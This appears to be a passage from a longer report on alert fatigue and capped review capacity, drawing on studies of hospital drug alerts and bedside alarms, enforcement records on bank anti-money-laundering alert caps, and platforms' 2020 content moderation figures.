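Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of overrides. In many of them, pharmacists or doctors used patients' charts to judge whether each override was appropriate. For allergy alerts, most of the studies that judged this found more than 80 percent of overrides appropriate. The share ranged from 12 to 87.5 percent for warnings about poor kidney function, and from 0 to 95 percent for drug interactions. Reviewers within a study agreed closely, so much of this spread probably comes from differences between hospitals, alerts and criteria. The criteria could also be generous. Reviewers might accept "will monitor" as a good reason for an override, but Poly and colleagues note that nobody confirmed that the doctor had then monitored the patient.

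Some overrides are clearly errors. In one intensive-care study in the review, potential or actual drug injuries followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. If a fifth of overrides were inappropriate, those rates would mean about 5.5 such injuries per 100 overrides, with 60 percent of them following inappropriate overrides.

The most recent large study is the hardest to reconcile with prescribers reading alerts carefully. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined every allergy alert shown to prescribers at a 1,306-bed hospital in Birmingham, Alabama, in 2023. Prescribers overrode 98.9 percent of the 101,492 alerts, accepting about three of the roughly 278 they saw each day.

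Most of these alerts seem to have been useless. Only 9.7 percent were for the exact drug on the patient's allergy list. In 70 percent of cases the patient had received the drug before, and in 52 percent they had received it after someone recorded the allergy. Masud and colleagues suggest that the hospital could suppress between 52 and 70 percent of its allergy alerts. They assume that patients tolerated the drugs they had received, but did not check this against the clinical notes. They also point out that a few drugs can cause a reaction in someone who tolerated them earlier.

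So the objection is largely right about the alerts. It doesn't follow that doctors are paying attention. If 95 of 100 alerts are false, a doctor who dismisses all 100 without reading them will be right 95 times, and a later chart review will find her overrides 95 percent appropriate. That figure would mainly measure the quality of the alerts. A better test of attention is whether doctors treat good alerts differently from bad ones, and the Boston and Birmingham studies allow a rough comparison:

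| Allergy alert | Overridden in Boston, 2004–2013 | Overridden in Birmingham, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact drug on the allergy list | 74.6% | 98.7% |
| Another drug in the same group | 89.1% | 99.0% |
| Drug in a related group | 80.7% | 98.7% |
| Recorded reaction could be life-threatening | 83.6% | 98.5% |
| Recorded reaction not life-threatening | 86.9% | 98.9% |

Prescribers in Boston distinguished exact matches from loose ones, but barely distinguished dangerous reactions from mild ones. In Birmingham, almost nothing affected how often doctors overrode alerts. They overrode 98.9 percent of alerts for patients who had already taken the drug and 98.8 percent of the rest. The difference should have been much larger if they had been using what they knew of the patient's history.

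Doctors at the Birmingham hospital told researchers they often see an alert coming and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default option. In Boston, where prescribers typed their reasons, about half wrote that the patient had tolerated the drug before, but some entered a single letter. The comparison suggests that the Birmingham doctors were rubber-stamping their own orders, and that most of the time this did no harm. It doesn't prove that attention has declined, because the hospitals had different software and patients, and the data come from different decades.

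### Alarms at the bedside

A bedside monitor in intensive care tracks a patient's heart rhythm, breathing, blood pressure and oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a reading passes a limit. Patients there can die within minutes, so a nurse can't leave an alarm for later.

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm in five adult intensive-care units at the University of California, San Francisco, for 31 days. The 461 patients set off 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per occupied bed per day, about one every eight minutes. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a systematic review, gives a count of the same order, 150 to 400 alarms per patient per shift, and reports that responding to them takes up 35 percent of an intensive-care nurse's working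 time.

Specially trained nurse scientists then checked 12,671 of the San Francisco alarms, all for dangerous heart rhythms, against the recordings. They judged 88.8 percent to be false. A single patient with weak electrical signals had produced 45 percent of the alarms checked, but even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80 percent of the rest were false as well. Movement was a common cause, since a patient brushing his teeth can produce a trace that looks like a fatal rhythm.

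True alarms weren't always useful either. Excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, the monitors correctly detected 168 episodes of ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heartbeat. Only 12 of these lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines call for treatment. Some unnecessary alarms were easy to prevent. One patient set off an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days, largely because his usual heart rate was just above the hospital's standard limit and nobody had adjusted the limit for him.

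Drew and colleagues counted alarms but didn't measure how nurses responded. Christopher Bonafide and colleagues measured this by filming nurses at a children's hospital. In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), they found that 87 percent of alarms in intensive care and 99 percent on an ordinary ward needed no action. The more of these a nurse had heard in the previous two hours, the longer she took to respond to the next alarm.

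*Video Analysis of Factors Associated With Response Time to Physiologic Monitor Alarms* (2017), a larger study on the ward, found that 50 of 11,745 alarms needed action. Nurses typically took about ten minutes to respond, but about one minute when the alarm signalled a potentially lethal heart rhythm. Nurses with a single patient took 3.5 minutes, compared with 10.6 for the others. Response times also grew by about 15 percent with each hour of the shift. This was not an experiment, and nurses with one patient differ from their colleagues in more than workload. Still, it is evidence that staffing matters, which the New York study could not provide.

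Patients can die when staff respond slowly to alarms. In 2010, a monitored patient at an American hospital died after several alarms for a low heart rate, and no one working on the unit remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

### A 39-fold overdose

In July 2013, four months after Drew and colleagues collected their data, the children's hospital at the same university gave a 16-year-old boy 38½ tablets of a common antibiotic instead of one. Robert Wachter, a doctor at the university, reconstructs what happened in *The Digital Doctor* (2015).

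The boy's doctor wanted him to have one tablet, which contains 160 milligrams of the main ingredient. She typed 160, but the field was set to milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The boy weighed 38.6 kilograms, so the computer multiplied the two and arrived at 38½ tablets. It showed the doctor an overdose alert, which she dismissed. The pharmacist who checked the order also got an alert and dismissed it. A robot packed the tablets. The nurse thought the number was strange, but when she scanned the barcode, the system confirmed that the tablets matched the order, so she gave them to him. He had a seizure and stopped breathing, but survived.

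The hospital's pharmacists were then handling about 350,000 medication orders a month and received alerts on nearly half of them. The warning about a 39-fold overdose looked the same as a warning about a dose slightly above the limit. Two people saw the warning, but they had learned to dismiss alerts like it many times a day. The nurse, who had no such habit, noticed the problem. She deferred to the computer because it appeared to have checked the dose already, although it had only checked that the tablets matched the order.

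### Rare targets are easier to miss

The boy's doctor and pharmacist were both busy, but in laboratory experiments people miss rare targets even when they have nothing else to do and as much time as they want.

In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task modelled on airport luggage screening. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and become quicker to answer "no".

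Some of those misses were accidental responses. When Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff repeated a similar search in 2007 but let volunteers correct their last answer, most of the additional misses disappeared. Later experiments with harder searches found that the effect persisted even when people could correct themselves. The effect also appears among professionals. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is very rare. Radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in the clinic, compared with 12 percent in a session where half the images showed cancer.

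Deciding whether a flagged payment or post is one of the few real cases is similar to searching a picture, although an alert points the reviewer to the problem. The system in the earlier example flags 109 cases, 9 of them real. That is close to the one-in-ten condition, so reviewers might miss 16 percent of the real cases and catch about 7.6. With the higher threshold, the system flags only 16 cases, 6 of them real, so even perfect reviewers would catch only 6.

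On these figures, the organisation would do better to keep the lower threshold and accept some inattention, if it has the staff. Raising the threshold helps only if reviewers facing the longer list would catch fewer than two-thirds of the real cases. In Birmingham, where prescribers accepted about one alert in a hundred, attention seems to have fallen far below that level.

### Too many alerts, too few true ones, and repetition

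Doctors could pay less attention to alerts because there are many, because few are true, or because the same ones repeat. These causes are hard to separate because they usually occur together. For example, when a hospital adds a rule that triggers too easily, doctors get more alerts, most of them false, and many reappear each time a doctor renews the prescription.

Ancker and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Baseman and colleagues that isolates the effect of message volume. Health workers received public health messages by email, fax or text, and for every additional message per week, the odds that they remembered what a message had said fell by 41 percent. These weren't false alarms, so volume alone can do harm. However, the trial measured recall rather than whether people acted on warnings. Studies comparing whole hospitals have not consistently found higher override rates where there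 are more alerts.

There is stronger evidence that a low share of true alerts reduces attention. The search experiments varied this share directly while holding the task constant. Boston prescribers were also much more likely to heed an exact-match alert than a same-group one, and the nurses in Bonafide's study responded faster to the alarms most likely to be serious. People seem to adjust their effort to how often an alert turns out to matter, which is sensible on average but dangerous when an alert of a usually unimportant kind is serious.

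An override rate can fall even when doctors pay no more attention to alerts. Suppose doctors override 93 of 100 alerts and the hospital then removes 50 that nobody ever accepted. Doctors now override 43 of 50, so the rate drops from 93 to 86 percent, although they still accept the same seven alerts. Hospitals that cut their alerts have saved people's time, but they must also show that doctors accept more of the good alerts that remain before concluding that attention has recovered.

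Repetition is the hardest cause to interpret. In Boston, prescribers overrode 77 percent of first-time allergy alerts and 90 percent of repeats. Fatigue could explain the difference, but many of the additional overrides are probably correct, because an alert usually repeats when someone has ordered the drug again, often for a patient who was fine the first time. There is less support for desensitisation in the strict sense, where people respond less to an equally useful alert only because it is familiar. Embi and Leonard's experiment is evidence for it, the Seoul study is consistent with it, and the results for the six reminders in New York mostly count against it.

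Even so, repeats are a good place to start cutting alerts. About 70 percent of the Boston alerts were repeats, and removing them leaves the first warning in place. In the New York data, clinicians who had overridden a drug alert overrode its later repeats 99.9 percent of the time, so the repeats rarely led them to correct a mistaken override.

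## Who moves the threshold when staff are short? Evidence from bank monitoring

Doctors who get too many alerts can dismiss them one at a time. A bank can also set its software to raise fewer alerts, so that investigators never see the rest. Several American banks did this when they were short of staff, and regulators and prosecutors later published extracts from their internal memos. The extracts show who set the limits, what reasons they wrote down and what the banks missed.

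### From a payment to a suspicious activity report

US law requires banks to watch for money laundering, the disguising of criminal proceeds as legitimate money. A large bank handles millions of payments a month, so software screens them first. Some programs apply rules, such as raising an alert when a personal account receives two or more transfers totalling at least $10,000 within five business days. Others score each transaction by how unusual it is for that customer.

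An investigator compares the alert with the customer's other transactions and with what the bank knows about the customer's business. She may also ask the local branch for an explanation. If the bank has reason to suspect that $5,000 or more came from crime, or can find no reasonable explanation for the activity, it must file a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, generally within 30 days. The report gives the police a lead but doesn't stop the payment. If nobody reviews an alert, the payment still goes through and the bank doesn't report it.

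The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which U.S. Bank's parent company accepted as true in 2018 to settle criminal charges, describes an April 2011 alert at the bank, then the fifth largest in the country. The alert was on an account linked to the brother of Scott Tucker, a payday lender. An analyst found 17 withdrawals of up to $250,000 and a series of $50,000 payments from Tucker's companies, and sent the branch a list of questions. A branch employee replied that he was hesitant to contact such a valuable customer. With the 30-day deadline approaching, the analyst closed the alert without receiving an explanation or filing a report. In 2017 a federal court convicted Scott Tucker of racketeering, wire fraud and money laundering.

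### A monthly quota at U.S. Bank

U.S. Bank began using a commercial monitoring program called SearchSpace in April 2004. The bank used the program to run a "Security Blanket" that scored every transaction once a month and a set of "Queries" that applied fixed rules. On the vendor's advice, the bank set the Security Blanket to produce a fixed number of alerts each month, regardless of the scores.

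Under a quota like this, the threshold changes without anyone resetting it. If 500 transactions score above 90 in March and 1,000 do in April, a bank with a quota of 500 reviews all of them in March but only half in April, so a transaction that scores 91 may get a review in March but not in April. U.S. Bank's quota also fell, from 1,500 alerts a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, while the bank was growing.

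The memos that recorded these cuts usually said that the bank wanted to concentrate on the Queries, which were better at finding suspicious activity. But the bank also limited how many of the Queries' alerts it investigated, which weakens that explanation. It had only 22 Queries and capped the six that usually produced the most alerts. For several Queries on wire transfers, staff used a "triage" process to choose a few alerts to investigate, and this process had no written procedure until a regulator asked about it in 2014. In June 2013, more than 57,000 customers, possibly including duplicates, triggered wire alerts. The bank reviewed fewer than 100 of them, or less than 0.2 percent.

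The bank also suppressed repeat alerts. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), an account that had triggered a Query alert couldn't trigger another for 90 days, however suspicious the new activity looked. A limited review of three Queries in 2013 found that this rule had suppressed about 6,888 "productive" alerts. Hospitals can remove many repeat warnings fairly safely, because the second is often about the same drug for the same patient. A bank customer's second alert may be about new transactions, so suppressing it is riskier, especially when the customer has just given the bank reason for suspicion.

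The bank had over $340 billion in assets in 2012 and, for much of this period, about 30 investigators. It paid them less than competitors did, and some left for other banks. As early as 2005, an internal document said that the limits on alerts were "increasingly based on staffing levels" and called this a risk.

In December 2009 the bank's anti-money-laundering officer wrote to his superior, the chief compliance officer, that reports to FinCEN would be 47 percent higher that year than in 2007 and inquiries from law enforcement 123 percent higher. Staff had grown by 15.6 percent. He described his people as "stretched dangerously thin" and asked for a meeting about hiring. He got no answer and asked again the following April. Several months later, the bank hired two investigators.

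The same officer also kept cases out of the queue. In July 2010 his staff proposed reviewing customers named in subpoenas and other legal demands, which they expected to add 340 alerts a month. A grand jury subpoena is among the strongest signs a bank gets that someone suspects a customer. He replied that 340 new alerts were not practical until he had the staff to work them, and the bank did not adopt the proposal then.

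### The test that the bank stopped

U.S. Bank had a good way to find out what its limits were costing. From at least 2007, it used below-threshold testing on several Queries and counted how many of the sampled alerts led to a report. These tests and two later checks found a good deal of suspicious activity that the bank's normal reviews had missed:

| Date of the check | What reviewers looked at | What they found |
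|---|---|---|
| By October 2009 | 47 items just below the threshold | 17 led to reports |
| Year to November 2011 | Samples below the threshold in four Queries | 30 to 80 percent led to reports |
| About 2014 | 68 accounts flagged in 2013 but left below the limits | 26 had no reasonable explanation |
| After the 2015 settlement with its regulator | 24,179 additional alerts from earlier transactions | 2,121 reports |

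A rate of 30 to 80 percent is very high for alerts the bank had decided not to review. Investigators could have expected to file 30 to 80 more reports for every extra 100 alerts they reviewed from just below those four thresholds. Members of the committee that set the thresholds wanted to lower them but had nobody to review the extra alerts.

In about April 2012 the bank stopped the testing instead. The reason recorded in the committee's minutes was that most of the customers the tests had identified would eventually rise above the threshold and be reviewed anyway. The employee who came up with this reason admitted to a colleague that it rested on a small sample, in which fewer than half of the customers had done so. It also didn't account for how long the bank would take to notice them. The colleague, who ran the monitoring program and wrote the minutes, knew that the regulator could ask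 to see them. He left out the real reason, which was that the tests kept finding suspicious activity the bank wasn't going to deal with.

A new anti-money-laundering officer joined in July 2012 and ordered an end to the quota on the Security Blanket. In February 2013 staff replaced it with fixed score thresholds, chosen to produce roughly the same 500 alerts a month. The monthly count then ranged from 380 to 610. This was slightly better because a jump in unusual activity could now produce more alerts, but staffing still determined the thresholds. The caps on the Queries lasted until 2014.

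In a later look-back, the bank ran old transactions through the system without the caps and filed 2,121 late reports, covering $719 million in transactions. FinCEN attributed 1,528 of them, worth over $318 million, to suppressed alerts, and the rest to other gaps, such as money transfers by people who weren't customers. The look-back mostly covered six-month periods, and the caps had lasted at least five years, so the total number of missed reports was probably several times higher.

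About 9 percent of the look-back alerts led to reports, far below the rates in the samples. The comparison is rough, because the populations differ and one report can cover several alerts. But some gap is unsurprising, because the sampled cases came from just below the threshold, where the excluded cases most likely to warrant a report should be. A bank deciding whether to lower its threshold slightly should use the rate from just below it. Applying that rate to all the unreviewed cases would badly overestimate how many reports the bank had missed.

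### Why the cap looked like tuning

Every bank adjusts, or "tunes", its thresholds, because a badly set rule can waste thousands of hours. When tuning works properly, staff use the results of past reviews to judge whether cases near the threshold are worth an investigator's time. U.S. Bank instead chose thresholds to match the number of cases its investigators could handle. An outsider who sees only the threshold can't tell which method the bank used.

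The bank also had reasonable explanations for most of the steps. The vendor had recommended the quota, and the Queries were better than the Security Blanket. The testing showed that these explanations were incomplete, because it measured what the thresholds left out. It was also the easiest part to remove, since nobody outside the bank depended on it, no customer would notice its absence, and stopping it freed investigators for other work.

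In 2008 and 2010 the bank gave its main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), documents that included monthly alert targets and results of the tests. But bank officials didn't tell the OCC that staffing determined the targets, even when it asked how they managed alerts. An OCC examiner had repeatedly warned them against fitting the monitoring to the size of the staff, so they knew the OCC would object.

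The shortage was hard to fix because responsibility was divided. The committee could change thresholds but couldn't hire anyone, and the chief compliance officer didn't act on the requests for staff he received. In 2013, the bank's new compliance officials prepared a presentation for the chief executive, but the chief compliance officer removed the references to alert caps before it was delivered. The limits came to light in 2014, when a new OCC examiner who had once worked at the bank found evidence of them and kept asking questions.

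In 2018 the parent company agreed to forfeit $528 million, and the OCC fined the bank $75 million. FinCEN set a penalty of $185 million but agreed to accept $70 million if the company paid the forfeiture in full. These sums were also for other failures, including the bank's handling of Tucker, so they can't be attributed to the caps alone. The bank has since spent more than $200 million on improvements. It now has 228 people whose duties include investigating alerts, about seven times as many as in 2012.

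FinCEN also announced a $450,000 fine against Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, for failing to prevent the violations. Two subordinates had told him that the caps made the system inadequate, and he had received the memos about overstretched staff. Ben Green complained that human oversight puts the blame on the official who checks the cases, but here FinCEN penalized a senior manager who could have done something about the shortage. That gives others in his position a personal reason to act.

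### Wachovia, TD Bank and a bank in Texas

U.S. Bank's managers had less excuse because FinCEN had already punished the same practice at Wachovia. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2010), which Wachovia accepted without admitting or denying the findings, describes how staff routinely tuned the bank's main monitoring system to raise about 300 alerts a month on accounts held for foreign banks. A separate system for wire transfers sometimes raised as few as 80 alerts a month, although Wachovia handled more than six million such transfers in that time. After the bank removed the caps in April 2009, the monthly number of alerts varied and sometimes exceeded 500.

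Each of the 300 alerts bundled 1,400 transactions on average, and as many as 30,000, so a month's alerts could cover about 420,000 transactions. A cap on alerts does little to limit the workload if there is no limit on how many transactions the software can put in each one. In 2008 a Wachovia unit also closed a backlog of about 5,000 alerts on cash transactions without sending them on for further review. Reviewers later sampled 100 alerts and found that 85 showed signs of suspicious activity and should have been sent on.

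The OCC (2010) blamed Wachovia for "placing too much emphasis on staffing considerations when setting alert parameters". After reviewing past transactions, the bank filed more than 4,300 suspicious activity reports, many of them late. FinCEN fined it $110 million, which *Civil Money Penalty Assessed Against Wachovia Bank* (2010) describes as FinCEN's largest penalty against a financial institution up to then, and the OCC (2010) added $50 million.

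At CommunityBank of Texas, the shortage showed up mainly as hurried reviews. Money Laundering News' *FinCEN Assesses Civil Penalty Against CommunityBank of Texas for AML Program Weaknesses* (2021) reports that the bank's three analysts each struggled to review 100 alerts a day. In an eight-hour day without breaks, that leaves less than five minutes per alert. FinCEN, which fined the bank $8 million, found its programme deficient over the same five years in which outside examiners had approved it, so outside checks can miss even an obvious shortage.

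TD Bank, the American arm of a large Canadian bank, limited alerts mainly by leaving transactions out of its monitoring. From January 2018 to April 2024, it did not monitor 92 percent of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A*. Senior executives had put what they called a "flat cost paradigm" ahead of adequate monitoring, much as Facebook put cost limits on its review of hate speech. TD agreed to pay $3.1 billion to four authorities (ABA Banking Journal, 2024).

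FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) gives more detail on how TD made these choices, though the bank admits only the facts also in its guilty pleas. In 2018 internal auditors found that the software wasn't monitoring all the countries that TD itself classed as high-risk. Managers then approved only changes that would leave the number of alerts unchanged or reduce false alarms. Staff could remove a country from the list when its risk fell but couldn't add one when its risk rose. Adding every high-risk country to the rules on cash machine withdrawals would have raised the number of alerts from those rules by more than 250 percent.

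TD also used rules that could hardly ever produce an alert. It monitored Zelle, a service for sending money between individuals, with rules designed for wire transfers. One applied only when at least $10,000 arrived within five business days, although Zelle had a limit of $10,000 over 30 days. The bank expected these rules to produce fewer than ten alerts a month. In 2020 it dropped a plan to include Zelle in some of its rules on terrorist financing because a trial run had produced too many alerts. It introduced a separate rule for Zelle in 2023.

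TD had an ordinary backlog as well. In 2018 more than 70,000 alerts were waiting for review. When a senior executive called the situation "really concerning", the global head of anti-money-laundering replied, among other things, that the bank could "identify opportunities to scale back review or investigative rigor". But the backlog appeared in red on reports to the board for years, and by 2020 the bank had brought it under control with more staff, overtime and other changes. By contrast, when employees proposed monitoring domestic electronic transfers in 2012, a manager refused. That gap was still there more than a decade later, and TD started to deal with it only after a regulator noticed.

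This is only one bank, and closing the gap would have cost far more than clearing the backlog. TD estimated that it would need almost three times its anti-money-laundering staff to handle the additional alerts. Still, the comparison supports the idea that managers feel some pressure to hire when they can see a queue, and almost none when cases never enter one.

Hiring reviewers at one stage doesn't help much if the next stage can't act on what they find. As investigators cleared the alerts, they asked the bank to close more accounts, but until about the summer of 2019, one person reviewed all the requests to close personal accounts. Between 2018 and 2021, customers whose accounts were waiting for closure received more than $5 billion.

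### When a limit is legitimate

Banks can fairly reply that they have to set a threshold somewhere. Even with unlimited money, reviewing every slightly odd payment would mean questioning huge numbers of innocent customers. Under a 2020 federal law on money laundering, banks should direct more attention and resources to higher-risk customers and activities than to lower-risk ones. The requirements set out in the U.S. Bank case are that a bank test its thresholds, document why they suit its risks, and employ enough people for those risks and its transaction volume. They don't require it to catch everything.

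The look-back at U.S. Bank gives this reply some support, since about ten of every eleven additional alerts produced no report. A report also isn't proof of a crime. Investigators who worry about being blamed may file on anything they can't explain, which would raise the rates in the below-threshold tests. FinCEN says that some of the late reports described possible crimes, including suspected drug trafficking, but it doesn't say how many led to a prosecution. The harm from the caps is therefore uncertain, but the bank couldn't use that uncertainty in its defence, because it had stopped collecting the evidence that might have shown the harm was small.

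In 2015, New York's financial regulator proposed a rule that would have barred banks from changing their monitoring because they lacked the resources to review the alerts. The final rule, issued in 2016, dropped the ban. It instead requires banks to document any part of their system that needs major improvement and what they are doing about it, and to certify each year that they comply. The ban would have been awkward to apply. It would have stopped an honest bank from retiring its least useful monitoring rule to free investigators for better cases, and a bank that wanted to cheat could still have described its cuts as tuning.

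A better distinction is between open and hidden limits. A limit is open if the people answerable for the risk know that it was set because of staffing and regularly see a sample of what it leaves out. They can then decide whether to hire, shrink the business or accept the loss. If the limit is hidden, they cannot make that decision. By this standard, a bank could openly cap its alerts at 500 a month, as long as its board and regulator knew that the next 100 alerts would have led to 30 reports.

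NIST, a US government agency, runs the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of security flaws in software. Its analysts add details such as severity scores and lists of affected products, but new flaws have been arriving faster than they can process them. In 2026 NIST openly limited this work, announcing that it would give priority to certain groups of entries, including flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting and flaws in software used by the federal government. The others stay in the catalogue, marked as not scheduled for processing. A company that relies on the database can therefore see that nobody has analysed an entry and do the work itself. It can also complain if it thinks NIST has chosen the wrong priorities.

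A bank can't publish its thresholds, because launderers would keep their payments just under them. Many already split up cash deposits to avoid the report a bank must file on cash transactions above $10,000. But a bank can still show its thresholds and the test results to its board and regulator. Good records also matter, but in October 2025 FinCEN and the bank regulators told banks that they aren't required to document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report. This saves investigators time, but without notes it is harder to find out later whether someone examined an alert or merely closed it.

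Testing below the threshold is also limited to cases that the software has scored or flagged. It could have exposed the quota at U.S. Bank but not the transfers that TD never monitored. To find those, a bank has to sample payments from outside the system, where real cases are much rarer than just below a threshold. At a base rate of 0.1 percent, investigators would have to review about 1,000 random payments to find one. A bank that is short of investigators will struggle to do that, but it can at least list the kinds of payment that its software doesn't check, which requires no investigators.

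## What happens to cases nobody reviews? Evidence from content moderation

When nobody reviews a bank's alert, the payment goes through. A social media company can either leave a doubtful post up until a moderator rules on it, or take it down and let the user complain. In spring 2020 the large platforms had to choose between these defaults for millions of posts at once, because the pandemic had sent their moderators home. Their published figures allow a rough comparison of the two.

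### How a post reaches a moderator

According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs*, software alone removes spam and new copies of videos that reviewers have already rejected. People review the other videos that the software flags.

Facebook merged users' reports and classifiers' flags into one list in 2020. In Facebook's *Press Call Transcript* (2020), Guy Rosen, its vice president of integrity, explained that software now ranked all the waiting posts together. A post moved up the list if it looked severe or if many people were seeing it. Live videos ranked high, and so did posts in which someone seemed about to take their own life.

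Ranking makes good use of scarce reviewers, but in an overloaded queue it also determines which posts never get reviewed. If moderators can handle 70 of every 100 posts and always start at the top, the bottom 30 will be mostly the same kinds of post every day. For example, a personal insult that only a dozen people have seen may never reach a moderator.

Around that time, about three million Facebook posts a day were up for review, according to a study by Paul Barrett of New York University cited by Scripps News. NYU Stern's *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* reports that Facebook's 15,000 moderators also covered Instagram and that most worked for outside firms. Even if all of them worked every day and only on Facebook, each would have had 200 posts a day to review, or 2.4 minutes per post in an eight-hour shift. The overworked analysts at CommunityBank of Texas had about twice as long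 for each alert.

### What each default costs

A post does most of its harm early. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023) followed the Facebook pages of American news publishers for three weeks from mid-December 2020. In that time, 3,843 posts disappeared, 0.28 percent of the total, and the researchers think Facebook removed most of them. They estimate that the removals prevented only about 21 percent of the posts' potential engagement, because most of the likes, comments and shares had come before the posts went down.

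A simple rule shows what a sensible default depends on. The platform should take an unreviewed post down if

p × V > (1 − p) × R

where p is the probability that the post breaks the rules, V is the harm it would still do if it stayed up, and R is the harm of removing a legitimate post. For a video that seems to show a suicide, V is so large that removal makes sense even at a low p. For a doubtful joke, V may be smaller than R, and the platform should then remove it only if it is fairly sure. V also shrinks while the post waits, so a late removal prevents less harm than a quick one. How V compares with R is partly a value question, since it weighs one person's safety against another's freedom to speak.

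The two kinds of mistake also differ in who complains. A user whose video is removed gets a notice and can usually appeal, while the target of a post that stays up may never learn that software flagged it days earlier.

### YouTube took more videos down

YouTube reported in *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) that, with fewer reviewers available, it let its software remove more videos without human review, knowing that some of them broke no rule. Limiting the software to the flags that the remaining reviewers could check would have kept decisions accurate but left more harmful videos up. For violent extremism and child safety, YouTube accepted a higher share of mistakes than usual.

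Android Central's *YouTube removed nearly 6 million videos for violations in a three-month period* has the figures for late 2019. For early 2020, the Cato Institute gives the number of removals before the change, and Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020) gives the number after it. The appeal figures come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*, and the last row comes from a copy of Google's *Transparency Report*.

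| Quarter | Videos removed | Appeals | Videos reinstated | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2019 | 5,887,021 | 108,779 | 23,471 | 22% |
| January–March 2020 | 6.1 million | 166,000 | about 40,000 | 25% |
| April–June 2020 | 11,401,696 | 325,000 | 161,000 | 50% |
| Later quarter, copy of March 2025 | 9,456,987 | 482,453 | 72,301 | 15% |

The first row is approximate because Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records a June 2020 revision of the late-2019 appeals data. YouTube wrote that removals had more than doubled in the second quarter of 2020, but these counts show a rise of about 87 percent. Removals for violent extremism rose much faster, from about 260,000 to 921,000.

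Half of the appeals succeeded, twice the usual share, so the software was clearly making more mistakes. YouTube reinstated 161,000 videos, or 1.4 percent of those it removed. The total number of mistakes is much harder to estimate, but it was probably a good deal higher, because owners appealed fewer than 3 percent of the removals. YouTube says that in a normal quarter its reviewers clear millions of videos that the software has flagged. If the software had removed only a fifth of two million such videos, it would have wrongly removed 400,000.

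YouTube made its default less harsh by mostly not issuing strikes, the penalties that can eventually cost a user the whole channel, for videos that no person had reviewed. It also assigned extra staff to appeals. Reviewers had 325,000 cases to look at instead of 11.4 million because the videos' owners chose which ones to appeal. This saves a lot of reviewer time, but it works only if people whose videos are legitimate know that they can appeal and think it worth the trouble.

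Later in 2020, YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the Financial Times that human moderators were vetting potentially harmful videos again, as Search Engine Journal reported. In the later quarter in the table, owners appealed about 5 percent of removals and won far less often. The return of reviewers can't explain the whole difference, because rules and software also changed in the years between the two periods.

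### Facebook used both defaults

Facebook's results for the same months varied by type of post. The figures below come from two reports by Rosen, *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* and *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020*, and from Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide*. They count posts Facebook acted on, usually by removing them or covering them with a warning.

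| Type of post | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 | July–September 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 million | 277,400 | 1.3 million |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Instagram | about 1 million | 481,000 | 1 million |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 25.4 million | 15.1 million | 19.2 million |
| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |

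The number of suicide and self-injury posts that Instagram acted on fell by 79 percent and then recovered completely. Rosen blamed the fall on a shortage of reviewers. Moderators could not easily review such images at home around their families, and Facebook had brought only a few people back to its offices. Posts that a reviewer would have removed presumably stayed up. Rosen added that the company still prioritized the worst material, so the harm may have grown less than one would expect from the counts.

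Facebook's own figures for suicide-related content, which Gizmodo also reports, are weaker evidence. They fell from 5 million in late 2019 to 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020 and 911,000 in the second. Most of that drop came in the first quarter, when moderators were at their desks until March. Meta, Facebook's parent company, also revised some of its 2020 figures for this category, according to its *Corrections and adjustments*.

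For hate speech, Facebook let software act alone more often. The number of posts Facebook acted on more than doubled and stayed high as reviewers returned, which fits Rosen's explanation that detection had improved in English, Spanish and Burmese. So Facebook took down posts without review when it trusted its software with that type of content, but posts that needed a person's decision tended to stay up.

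Facebook also stopped some of its measurements. It normally estimates prevalence, the share of content views that go to rule-breaking posts, but it had no estimates for violent content or adult nudity in the second quarter of 2020 because it had prioritized removing content over measuring prevalence. As a result, Facebook knew least about its unreviewed cases when their number was highest. U.S. Bank had a worse motive when it stopped testing below its thresholds, but the effect was similar.

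Users had little chance to get mistakes corrected. Facebook told people who disagreed with a removal that it would note their feedback but probably wouldn't review the post again. EFF, an American digital rights group, found no appeals on Instagram and very few on Facebook in the second quarter. In the first quarter, Instagram had restored 690 posts it had removed as terrorist content, 500 of them after an appeal. In the second quarter, it restored 70.

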